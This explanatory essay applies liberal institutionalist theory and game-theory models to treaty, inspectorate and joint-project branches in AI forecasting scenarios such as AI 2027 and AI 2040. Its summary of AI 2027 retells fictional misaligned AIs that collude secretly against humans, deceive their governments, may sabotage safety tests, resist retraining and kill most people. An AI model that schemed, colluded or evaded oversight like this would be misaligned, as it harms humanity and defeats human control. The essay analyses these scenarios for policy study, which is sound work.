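# Liberal institutionalist premises behind treaty and international-agency branches in AI scenarios

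## What does liberal institutionalism say about cooperation between rivals?

Liberal institutionalism is the theory that self-interested states can cooperate without a world government, because institutions provide information, bring states together repeatedly and make agreements easier to reach. It is one of the most influential approaches in international relations, the study of how states deal with one another. Its main competitor is realism, whose proponents expect states to compete for power and security and to place little trust in each other's promises.

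The theory matters for AI because many scenarios of advanced AI include a path on which rival states, usually the United States and China, stop racing and bind themselves by a treaty, an inspectorate or a joint project. One example is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) from 2030 to 2040. No higher authority can make the two governments keep their agreement, so whether such a path is believable depends on when rivals keep agreements that no one can enforce.

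### Anarchy and the prisoner's dilemma

Scholars of international relations use the word anarchy for the absence of any authority above states that can enforce their promises. It does not mean disorder. As Oye pointed out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), states under anarchy have produced arms control and tariff truces as well as arms races and trade wars. But a government that breaks a treaty faces only other governments, not a court that can enforce the agreement as it would a company's contract.

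The prisoner's dilemma shows why this is a problem even when both sides would gain from a deal. In *After Hegemony* (1984), the book that gave liberal institutionalism its standard form, the political scientist Robert Keohane describes two partners in crime whom a district attorney questions separately. Each serves thirty days if both stay silent and a year if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves five years. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve a year instead of thirty days.

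Two states developing AI, A and B, can face the same choice between holding back, which means keeping to an agreed limit, and racing. Each cell in the table gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so they end with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Greed is only part of the problem, because even a state with no wish to get ahead would race for fear of getting 0. A promise to hold back doesn't help, since it doesn't change the payoffs in the table.

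In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs must rank from highest to lowest as cheating (5), mutual restraint (3), mutual racing (1) and being cheated (0). Mutual restraint must also be worth more than the average of cheating and being cheated, here 2.5, or the players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other. Keohane's own payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 meet both conditions and give the same result.

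The order of the payoffs is an assumption about what governments want. If a government preferred an open race to mutual restraint, there would be no bargain for an institution to protect. If both governments believed that winning the race would mean losing control of the AI, the temptation to cheat would shrink or vanish, and each would mainly need reassurance that the other saw things the same way. Payoffs also depend on the players' surroundings. In Keohane's example, a prisoner in the Mafia who expects his associates to murder him for confessing will keep quiet, whatever the district attorney offers.

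### What institutions change

Keohane started from the realists' assumption that states are rational egoists, which seek to increase their own welfare and care nothing for anyone else's, and tried to show that the realists' pessimism does not follow from it. He also distinguished cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each state's selfish policy happens to suit the others, so they need no agreement. Cooperation starts from conflict and requires governments to adjust their policies to one another, often under threat of retaliation. By this definition, states have something to cooperate about only when their policies conflict, as those of rivals do.

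Keohane then drew on the economist Ronald Coase, who had argued that people who harm one another can often bargain their way to an efficient result without a regulator. Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties a laundry's washing. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to move its drying indoors. If the laundry pays the factory some sum in between to stop the soot, both come out ahead. Coase's result requires clear legal liability, perfect information and costless bargaining. World politics has none of these, so Keohane inverted the theorem, arguing that states will often miss deals that would benefit them all, and that they build institutions to partly provide the missing conditions. He used the term "regime" for the rules, procedures and organisations that govern states' conduct on one issue.

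He thought information was the most important of the three gaps, and he explained it with the market for used cars. A buyer who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offers a low price to cover the risk. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so trades that would have benefited both sides never happen. A secretive government has the same problem as the honest seller. It may intend to keep an agreement, but outsiders cannot see this, so they trust its promises less. Regimes help by setting standards against which members can judge one another, bringing officials into regular contact, and employing staff who give everyone the same information.

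International institutions rely on their members to punish rule-breakers, and Keohane acknowledged that members rarely did. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade regime of the time, allowed retaliation, but members had used the provision only once, to no effect. He thought governments were more strongly motivated to comply because breaking one rule could hurt them on other issues. Suppose makers of nuts and bolts press their government for import quotas. The quotas might be worthwhile on their own, but they would break a GATT rule, and the government also wants other countries to open their markets to its semiconductors. Those countries might be less willing to do so after the breach. Joining GATT does not change the government's goals or power, but it gives the government more information about its partners, firmer expectations of what they will do, and more to lose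 from breaking a rule.

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist known for his computer tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, joined Keohane in extending the argument to security as well as economics. In "Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy" (1985), they named three features that affect whether states cooperate: how far their interests overlap, how much the future weighs in present decisions, and how many players there are. Institutions can affect all three. Axelrod and Keohane thought that institutions make reciprocity, the practice of answering like with like, more regular and easier to sustain, but do not replace it.

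Keohane originally developed the theory for trade, money and oil among the advanced market economies, most of them American allies. He also noted that where force is of little use, as among those countries, sudden violence is less likely to cut their dealings short. The United States and China are military rivals, and AI has military uses, so anyone applying the theory to an AI race between them has to check its premises again.

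### Four premises

Keohane gave no list of premises, but his argument leans on four, and so does any treaty or agency for AI.

Repeated interaction means that the parties expect to keep dealing with each other long enough for the later losses from cheating to outweigh the immediate gain. The weight they give those later dealings is called the shadow of the future. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can follow tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move, so the player answers cheating by cheating in the next round. The payoffs determine how much weight the future must have to sustain cooperation. Without repetition, the single-round table applies and both sides race. A government would see itself as playing that single round if it expected the first state to reach superintelligence to win permanently.

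Verifiability is how well each party can tell whether the others are complying. Tit for tat requires each player to see the other's last move. If inspection is poor, a state that cheats may build up a lead undetected, and others may retaliate against an honest state for something it did not do. Poor inspection can also prevent an agreement, because a state that intends to comply cannot prove it.

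Issue linkage joins two or more issues in one bargain, so that a party losing on one gains on another. This can make agreement possible when a bargain on one issue would be too lopsided. For example, a state that accepts a limit on AI might receive trade concessions in return. Linkage also means that a state that cheats on one issue can lose benefits on the others. Keohane expected linkage to be easiest inside a single regime, since government departments resist giving something up so that another can gain. Where linkage is impossible, the terms on AI alone have to satisfy every party, and the state that is ahead may see no reason to sign.

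Regime stickiness is the tendency of institutions to survive after the interests or power relations that created them have changed. Keohane argued that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. Members have already done the work of building them, the officials know one another, and a replacement would mean starting again. He pointed to GATT and the International Monetary Fund, which outlived the American dominance that had produced them. If AI institutions are not sticky, an agreement will last only until one party's position improves enough to make leaving attractive, which could happen soon because the technology is changing fast. Stickiness does not help rivals reach a first agreement, because it applies only to institutions that already exist.

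Realists doubt that these mechanisms work where survival is at stake, because a state that fears its rival may refuse a deal that benefits both if the rival would gain more. Some, most prominently John Mearsheimer, also argue that institutions largely reflect the distribution of power and have little influence of their own.

### Three kinds of institution

Many proposals for governing AI borrow their designs from existing institutions. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts 49 proposals for new bodies into seven models. Two of these models, enforcement of restrictions and joint research, correspond to the two institutions people invoke most often in this debate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and CERN.

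The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. An IAEA for AI would set standards or limits for the most capable AI systems, send inspectors to laboratories and data centres, and report breaches to its member states. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the proposal gained prominence in spring 2023, when three founders of OpenAI called for such a body for "superintelligence efforts" and UN Secretary-General António Guterres then supported the idea. Within a year, many people working on the question expected a patchwork of overlapping institutions instead.

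CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where member states share machines that few could afford alone. In a CERN for AI, governments would pool money, researchers and compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI) to develop advanced systems in a single joint project. An IAEA for AI would instead monitor projects that its members run separately.

A compute treaty would limit or monitor AI through the compute it uses. This is attractive because chips and data centres are physical, so inspectors can count them more easily than they can examine software. The treaty might cap the computation used in a single training run, or require states to declare their chips and accept inspection. *AI 2040* contains a very ambitious version. Dave Friedman's critical essay, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, describes it as seeking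 declarations and hardware changes for about 99 percent of the world's AI compute, with each side inspecting the other. Such a treaty would probably need an agency to run it, so the treaty and agency designs can overlap.

*International AI Institutions* warns that proposals modelled on organisations from decades ago often underestimate how much global governance has changed since. States now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing bodies before founding new ones, and the United States has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

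### Scenario branches, and what "plausible" means

A scenario is a detailed story of how the future might go, and a branch is one of the paths it can take from a given point. In a treaty or agency branch, states bind themselves through a treaty, an inspectorate or a joint project. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built five core scenarios for advanced AI, mainly by varying how fast AI improves and whether one actor or several control it. Each scenario then splits into two paths, giving ten endings.

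Scenario writers usually present their scenarios as plausible, which is a weaker claim than probable. A branch is plausible if each event in it has a cause and each actor has a reason for what it does, but it is probable only if the whole chain of events is likely to happen. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the British government published in June 2026, combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures so that officials can test policies against each. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of several.

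A scenario can seem plausible at every step and still be unlikely overall. Suppose a treaty branch has six steps: leaders become alarmed, they open talks, they agree on limits, their legislatures approve, inspectors get access, and both sides comply for ten years. If each step has an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the whole branch has a chance of 0.8^6, or about 26 percent. At 70 percent a step, it falls to about 12 percent. Adding detail can make a story easier to believe while making it less likely, because every added event also has to happen.

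In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends its plan as "plausible enough to aim for" but does not present it as a prediction. Friedman reports that individual authors gave the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and that they estimated in their analysis a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. Those figures date from July 2026 and may no longer hold. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, and he discussed the change on a podcast from Lawfare, a legal and security publication.

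A scenario can be useful even if it is improbable. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a method the same group uses, called scenario scrutiny, which involves taking a proposed policy, trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and seeing where the story breaks down. A treaty branch is most likely to break down at one of the four premises. The story might have a government honour limits it could secretly break, or accept a permanent disadvantage for nothing in return, and a reader caught up in the plot could easily miss the problem.

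## How do AI scenarios arrive at a treaty or an international agency?

Treaty and agency branches appear in forecasts, recommendations and research agendas, which should be judged by different standards. Forecasters claim that events are likely to go roughly as they describe, so they should give reasons to expect governments to sign. A recommendation is meant to persuade one government, so its writers can assume that government takes the advice. They should still argue that other governments would respond as described, and that the plan would work if they did. A research agenda can leave the hardest steps unsolved if it lists them as open questions.

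### *AI 2027*: the diplomats fail and the AIs make a deal

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues on 3 April 2025, follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, as they race towards superintelligence. The five wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and started over many times before they had a story they found plausible. They said on its website that they aimed for predictive accuracy and were not recommending anything.

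Human diplomacy achieves almost nothing in the story. In August 2027 American diplomats outline an arms control treaty for AI. They note that large data centres are hard to hide and that nuclear treaties could provide a starting point, but officials in Washington prefer to extend the American lead. China has more to gain from a limit because it has only about 10 percent of the world's AI compute, while American companies together have 70 percent, but its overtures produce no agreement.

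In October a whistleblower leaks a memo with evidence that Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest system, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than those its developers intended. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. In Washington, a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4. DeepCent is only two months behind, and a last-minute treaty seems far-fetched to the committee. The story has two endings, depending on how the committee votes.

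In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. By mid-2028 Agent-5 is superintelligent, and it and its Chinese counterpart, both misaligned, have secretly agreed to support each other against humans. Each persuades its own country's military to arm against the other country. In 2029, after long debates in which both sides rely on AI advice, the two governments agree to end the arms build-up. The central term, proposed by the AIs, is that a single new system called Consensus-1 will replace them both. The AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together, and international monitors watch the two countries install it. The governments believe Consensus-1 will help both nations flourish, but it serves the AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

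In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains models whose reasoning people can read. To protect OpenBrain's position, the President uses emergency powers to sell it most of its American rivals' compute, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. The Chinese government fears it will never catch up. It wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if it cannot get this.

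In *AI 2027*, diplomats consider a pause, a CERN for AI and an IAEA for AI in December 2027, all of which people have proposed in real life. Engineers in both countries have already worked on ways to enforce these options. The talks fail because neither government wants to be seen as giving in, and neither is convinced that technical verification would guarantee the other's honesty. The United States tightens its export controls instead. This episode is the closest the scenario comes to the cooperation that Keohane described.

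The same problem returns at a summit in June 2028. American diplomats warn that China's newest system, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. They do agree to use their own older models to run tests that an American AI has designed, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans reply that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, and the discussion stalls.

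A month later, the two AIs settle the matter themselves. Without its government's knowledge, DeepCent-2 makes an offer to Safer-4, the American superintelligence, which is loyal to its overseers. DeepCent-2 doesn't care about China and will betray it for a share of the resources in space. The AIs divide those resources according to each side's power, so most go to Safer-4. They also draft a "decoy" treaty for the public, which gives both countries nearly everything they want. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Both governments accept the treaty.

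The two AIs design a new AI, again called Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce the treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. They also design chips that can run only this AI. From August 2028 the two countries replace their old chips in stages and at the same pace, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. Inspectors don't have to find every old chip, because once most of the chips on both sides run AIs bound by the treaty, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat its own AIs in something like a civil war. The public celebrates, and the threat of war recedes. In 2030, however, China's AI systems help to overthrow the Communist Party, and the world moves towards a federal government that has the United Nations' name but is under American control.

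Neither ending illustrates liberal institutionalism well. Consensus-1 is the kind of higher authority that anarchy lacks, and the two governments keep their bargain because they have installed this enforcer, not because they can inspect each other and expect to deal again. Only the months of staged chip replacement resemble ordinary arms control, with each side taking a step on condition that the other does too.

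The slowdown ending is also less of a forecast than the race ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues finished the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the slowdown ending to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football, and says it proves only that things could in theory turn out well. He adds that critics of *AI 2027* complained that it offered no practical way forward.

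### *AI 2040*: a president proposes a deal

The AI Futures Project's answer was *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered its release on 9 July 2026. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* (2026), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the named authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Four of them also wrote *AI 2027*. In his interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo described the new scenario as a way to present policy recommendations and said it simply assumes that the government follows them.

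Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing without being a co-author, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the scenario because the story requires it. Everyone else acts naturally, and other countries try to thwart America whenever they have an incentive. The scenario therefore needs a reason for China to agree, but it can assume that America would ask.

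The story begins with a race like the one in *AI 2027*, except that superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, but the Act changes little. By 2028 AI companies may be spending more on data centres than the United States spends on its military, and AI is the main issue in the presidential election. The candidates argue over five options, which the scenario labels with letters. The table lists them from fastest to slowest.

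| Plan | Pace of American AI development | Policy towards China |
|---|---|---|
| D | As fast as possible | Win the race |
| C | A few months slower, for safety | Keep a small lead |
| B | Somewhat slower again | Hold China back with export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| A | Gradual and open to inspection | Make a verified deal to slow down together |
| S | Shut down | Make a deal to stop |

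In 2029 the new president, whose identity the scenario leaves open, adopts Plan A. By then a series of "Mythos moments" has convinced officials in Washington that they are losing control of events. The phrase refers to Mythos, an Anthropic model that drew an unusually strong response from the American government in 2026. Analysts keep warning that China will overtake America if America slows down alone, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together.

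According to Alexander, China agrees partly because its leaders share some American worries: change is too fast, it is disrupting society, and nobody can rule out a catastrophe. China is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The two governments do not trust each other, so the agreement has to benefit each of them even if the other cheats as much as it can.

The scenarios start with chips, because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all in the United States, China or places that depend on one of the two. The two governments order these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and each sends inspectors to check. They then trace the chips already in use and move them to licensed data centres, which auditors from the other side can enter.

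Some data centres serve customers, whose conversations stay as private as they are today. Limited connections between the chips make these centres very inefficient for training new models. Research and training take place in other centres, where companies have to publish their work. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that inspectors there might also come from countries such as Singapore and Switzerland. He thinks the openness would not only aid verification but also help scientists study how training goes wrong and let companies in other countries catch up, so that no single firm or government monopolised AI. As a fail-safe, the plan lets each side destroy the data centres built under the deal if the deal breaks down.

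Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked what they were doing, and there would be no world regulator, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) write-up of an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Kokotajlo imagined hundreds of American and Chinese officials in regular contact, rather than leaders signing a treaty and going home. He compared this to the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union coordinated constantly although they had recently been hostile and were still spying on each other.

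A dispute arises under this system in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Such AI would be very valuable but would undermine safety checks that rely on studying a model before release. Chinese regulators see no problem, and American ones want a ban. The disagreement reaches the two presidents, who shout and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban on condition that America adopts it too. The AI Futures Project expects such cases to lead to a general rule that all countries ban a practice if most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

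A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that Plan A leaves out half of an agreement, because it has detailed provisions for monitoring and destroying compute but no procedure for deciding what to allow. Governments usually sign treaties to narrow what they will have to fight about later, as with the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that even muddling through case by case would be a large improvement if everyone could see the research. Plan A therefore supplies the information that Keohane expected from a regime but hardly any of the rules.

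Other countries join after the two main powers have settled the terms. Alexander describes them as observers with less than a real vote. They follow the rules and in return receive data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates. He calls their participation a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, since no other country could do much with AI on its own. Kokotajlo gives them more weight, because he wants the deal to include every country that has a major AI programme or controls part of the chip supply chain.

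From the early 2030s, the two governments together raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities, because they fear that an agreement with a fixed ceiling would eventually collapse. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI matches the most capable people. Billions of copies of these systems then work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, inside data centres they cannot leave. The systems also transform the economy. Uneven growth could start another arms race, so the governments restrict the fastest-growing industries to special zones that all parties monitor.

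Around 2040, once researchers are confident they have solved alignment, governments give AI systems control over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer. Presidents still make policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and can refuse to launch them. Superintelligence follows soon after. If alignment is still unsolved, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

Kokotajlo has since had doubts about the order of events in the story, in which nothing important happens until the deal with China. He told Lawfare that America would more realistically pass serious rules at home first, which would make a deal more likely because there would already be a working version for China to match.

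### Stopping instead of slowing down

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, favours something closer to Plan S. In May 2025 its Technical Governance Team published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda that sorts about 400 questions under four scenarios. In "US National Project", the American government races to gain control over AI worldwide. In "Light-Touch", companies continue with little regulation. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep AI development slow by threatening to disrupt each other's projects. The team considers all three unacceptably dangerous and prefers the fourth, "Off Switch and Halt".

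In this scenario, countries first build an "Off Switch", the team's term for the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI work on demand. It would include ways to monitor and evaluate AI projects and to enforce restrictions. Countries may later use it to impose a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced AI, which would last until researchers could justify confidence that it was safe to continue. The team thinks this might take decades.

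Separating the stages makes the first one easier to defend. Governments that see no need for a halt today might still want to be able to call one, and the same tools would help against terrorism. But unlike *AI 2027*, the agenda has no plot. No particular event brings governments together, and the halt begins if and when there is enough political will. The agenda leaves open how to create a shared understanding of the risks and how to persuade countries to take part. The team also concedes that its preferred path would be difficult to implement and is not a complete strategy.

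MIRI's later draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, MIRI's Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown.

In "The Corked Bottle", one of eight scenarios published in July 2025 by RAND, an American policy research organisation, a large AI malfunction triggers a worldwide halt to AI development. An accident could have this effect by making winning the AI race look as dangerous as losing it, but only if both rival governments drew that lesson. A government whose rival had suffered the accident might instead blame the rival's carelessness and continue its own programme.

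AI progress can also slow in a scenario without any agreement. In "Plateau", one of five scenarios the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published in July 2025, developers run short of useful data, American investment stalls, and Europe builds small, cheap models that run locally. In "A Bright Winter", one of its two continuations, this slower period leads to trust and wide access to AI. Technical limits slow AI here, as a treaty does in other scenarios, so the hopeful outcome doesn't depend on rivals restraining themselves. AI progress in 2026 has been much faster than "Plateau" assumed, which makes this route to a good outcome less relevant now. CFG intended the scenarios as varied material for testing policies, so one wrong prediction does not count heavily against the set.

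### What the plots have in common

Only some of the scenarios move from a frightening incident to a quick agreement between Washington and Beijing. Plan A fits this pattern fairly well, and the malfunction in "The Corked Bottle" plays a similar role. In *AI 2027*, the leaked memo frightens the public and much of the world, but the American committee decides against a treaty because DeepCent is two months behind. Officials in Plan A have the same fear of China overtaking them, but they respond by proposing a deal. The two stories differ mainly in the president's judgement, which Plan A assumes is good.

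China's motive is more consistent. In both of the AI Futures Project's scenarios, it wants limits because it is behind. In the exchange about *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of Plan A's authors argued more generally that the side falling behind has more reason to want a deal than the leader. He accepted that if China caught up, the argument for its consent would weaken, while America would become more likely to want an agreement. The leader's decision to hold back is harder to explain, and Plan A takes it for granted.

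In these plots, two governments settle the terms, and the rest of the world watches, protests or joins later. Axelrod and Keohane listed the number of players among the things that affect whether states cooperate, and two is the easiest case. The agreements also work through chips, which are replaced in *AI 2027* and moved to places where inspectors can watch them in Plan A. MIRI's research questions include how governments could use chip controls to sustain a long moratorium.

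These similarities are weaker evidence because the scenarios are not independent of one another. The same group wrote *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, MIRI's agenda cites *AI 2027*, and CFG sought informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. Several teams may have arrived at a deal between the United States and China partly because they share a view of the problem.

The scenarios differ most in how long people have to maintain the agreement themselves. In *AI 2027*, treaty-bound AIs run enough of the chips to enforce the deal after a few months. In Plan A, governments have to maintain the agreement for about eleven years, from 2029 until the handover in 2040. MIRI's "Halt" has no planned handover, so states would have to maintain the agreement for as long as the research takes.

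## Does a race for advanced AI repeat in the way cooperation requires?

An agreement that has to last for years gives governments many chances to cheat and to retaliate against cheating. But the threat of retaliation works only on a government that will still be vulnerable to it, and many people who write about advanced AI expect that the first country to develop it will win permanently.

### How much the future has to matter

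In the payoff table for the two racing states, game theorists call the 5 for cheating T (temptation), the 3 for mutual restraint R (reward), the 1 for mutual racing P (punishment) and the 0 for being cheated S (the sucker's payoff). Now suppose that states A and B play repeatedly, with no fixed end. The discount factor, δ, is the value A places today on one unit of payoff in the next round. It measures the "shadow of the future" and is low if A is impatient or doubts that the game will continue.

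Suppose B follows a strategy known as grim trigger, which means holding back until A cheats and racing forever afterwards. If A also holds back, A gets R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

If A cheats, it gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth

T + δP / (1 − δ)

Holding back is at least as good as cheating when the first sum is at least as large as the second, and this simplifies to

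δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the discount factor δ must be at least 2/4, or 0.5, for A to keep the agreement. At 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and cheating 14, so A keeps it. At 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so A cheats. Milder punishments require more patience. Tit for tat forgives a cheater who returns to restraint, and with these payoffs it deters cheating only if δ is at least 2/3.

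A round lasts as long as it takes one side to notice what the other has done and respond, so slow detection also lowers δ.

The game must also have no known last round. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), gives the standard reason. In a final round, neither side has future cooperation to lose, so both race. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A treaty certain to expire in 2040 has this weakness. Plan A partly avoids it, because the pause can continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved, and nobody can be sure in advance which year will be the last.

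### When cheating can end the game

So far, the worst thing A can do to B is to take 5 for one round. Suppose instead that cheating gives A a chance q of a decisive win, meaning a lead in AI so large that B can never retaliate. Let the win be worth 10 a round forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 100 from the next round on. If A fails to win, the two sides race forever as before, which is worth 10 from the next round on. Cheating is then worth

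5 + 0.9 × [100q + 10(1 − q)] = 14 + 81q

Restraint is still worth 30. Cheating is worth 14 + 81q, which is more than 30 when q is above 16/81, or about 0.20. So even a government with a discount factor far above the 0.5 required in the ordinary game would break the agreement for a one-in-five chance of a decisive win. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the prize.

| Value of a decisive win per round | Total value from the next round | Cheating pays if the chance of winning exceeds |
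|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 59% |
| 7 | 70 | 30% |
| 10 | 100 | 20% |
| 50 | 500 | 4% |

Patience, which usually helps sustain cooperation, hardly helps here, because a government that cares more about the future places more value on a permanent win as well as on lasting restraint. If the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and the win is still worth 10 a round, the threshold rises only from about 20 to 22 percent.

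Restraint is even harder to sustain when one side fears that the other will cheat. Suppose A thinks that, in each round of restraint, there is a 5 percent chance that B will cheat, win decisively and leave A with nothing. The value of restraint to A then falls from 30 to about 21. If the value of cheating stays the same, an 8 percent chance of winning is now enough for A to cheat.

Abraham and colleagues built a model around the same feature. In it, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a single event that ends the game. They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets a larger payoff than the second, and if either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, which represents dangers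 such as misuse or loss of control.

For example, suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20. If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first, and a country that accelerates alone has a 75 percent chance. Accelerating alone brings an expected gain of 0.25 × 80, or 20. If the shared cost is less than 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is more than 20, they are in a coordination game, in which neither wants to accelerate if the other doesn't.

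In the repeated version, AGI has some chance of arriving in each round, and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress until it does. If that chance is low, the threat of retaliation can keep both countries at the baseline pace, provided that they do better in the meantime when both are cautious than when both accelerate. As AGI becomes more likely to arrive soon, the countries give more weight to the prize for being first and less to the threat of retaliation.

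This makes the timing in Plan A awkward. The president proposes the deal in 2029, the year before superintelligence is expected. Leaders are most alarmed then, but the shadow of the future is also shortest. An agreement could lengthen it, since slowing AI down would postpone the event that ends the game. The model leaves out this benefit because countries' choices in it affect who reaches AGI first but not when AGI arrives.

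RAND's later game models give less support to the idea that repetition encourages cooperation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a single-round game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, then repeated play, then the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the rivalry worse. The two countries might cooperate to limit proliferation under some conditions, but only when the models include shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment or the spread of AGI to others.

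Repetition can make cooperation harder in a technology race because the leader carries its advantage from one round into the next, so an early gain can be worth more in a long game than in a short one. In the standard theory, repetition makes cooperation possible, but that result applies to games whose rounds are all alike.

### Why belief in a decisive lead undercuts the treaty

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument against AI treaties in 2024. He thought that governments alarmed enough to take AI safety seriously would also see that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind." The temptation to break out of a treaty would then be too strong for arms control to be stable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes him at length.

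The AI Futures Project's scenarios depend on the belief that falling a few months behind could be fatal. This belief explains both the American committee's vote to keep using a suspect AI in the race ending of *AI 2027* and China's consent to the agreement in Plan A. One of Plan A's authors, replying to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, conceded that the argument for China's consent would be much weaker if China did not realise that "a gap of a few months could be fatal." But the same belief also gives both countries more reason to break the agreement later, because a few months of successful cheating could be decisive.

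The essay's author doubts the belief. He puts the American lead at about eight months and is unsure whether it will grow, whether it would bring general dominance, or whether China would see such dominance coming. If his doubts are right, an AI race is more like ordinary competition, which repeats, so the shadow of the future can support cooperation. But China would then have less reason to accept inspectors in its data centres.

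The scenarios can escape this difficulty if winning is itself dangerous. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* compares three outcomes: winning with an AI that stays under control, losing to a rival that has one, and disaster for everyone because the winner loses control. If neither side builds the AI, nothing changes. Let disaster be m times as bad as winning is good, and let d be the chance that the winner loses control. A state that expects its rival to hold back is better off holding back too if

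d > 1 / (1 + m)

The race is a stag hunt if the chance of losing control is above a threshold, which depends on how bad disaster would be compared with how good winning would be. If disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent. The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. In this game, each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, even if they play only once, so cooperation would not depend on repetition.

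Cooperation would still depend on trust. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good and the chance of losing control is 20 percent, A does better by holding back as long as it thinks B is less than about 56 percent likely to race. If the chance is 12 percent, just above the threshold, A will race if it thinks B is more than about 19 percent likely to.

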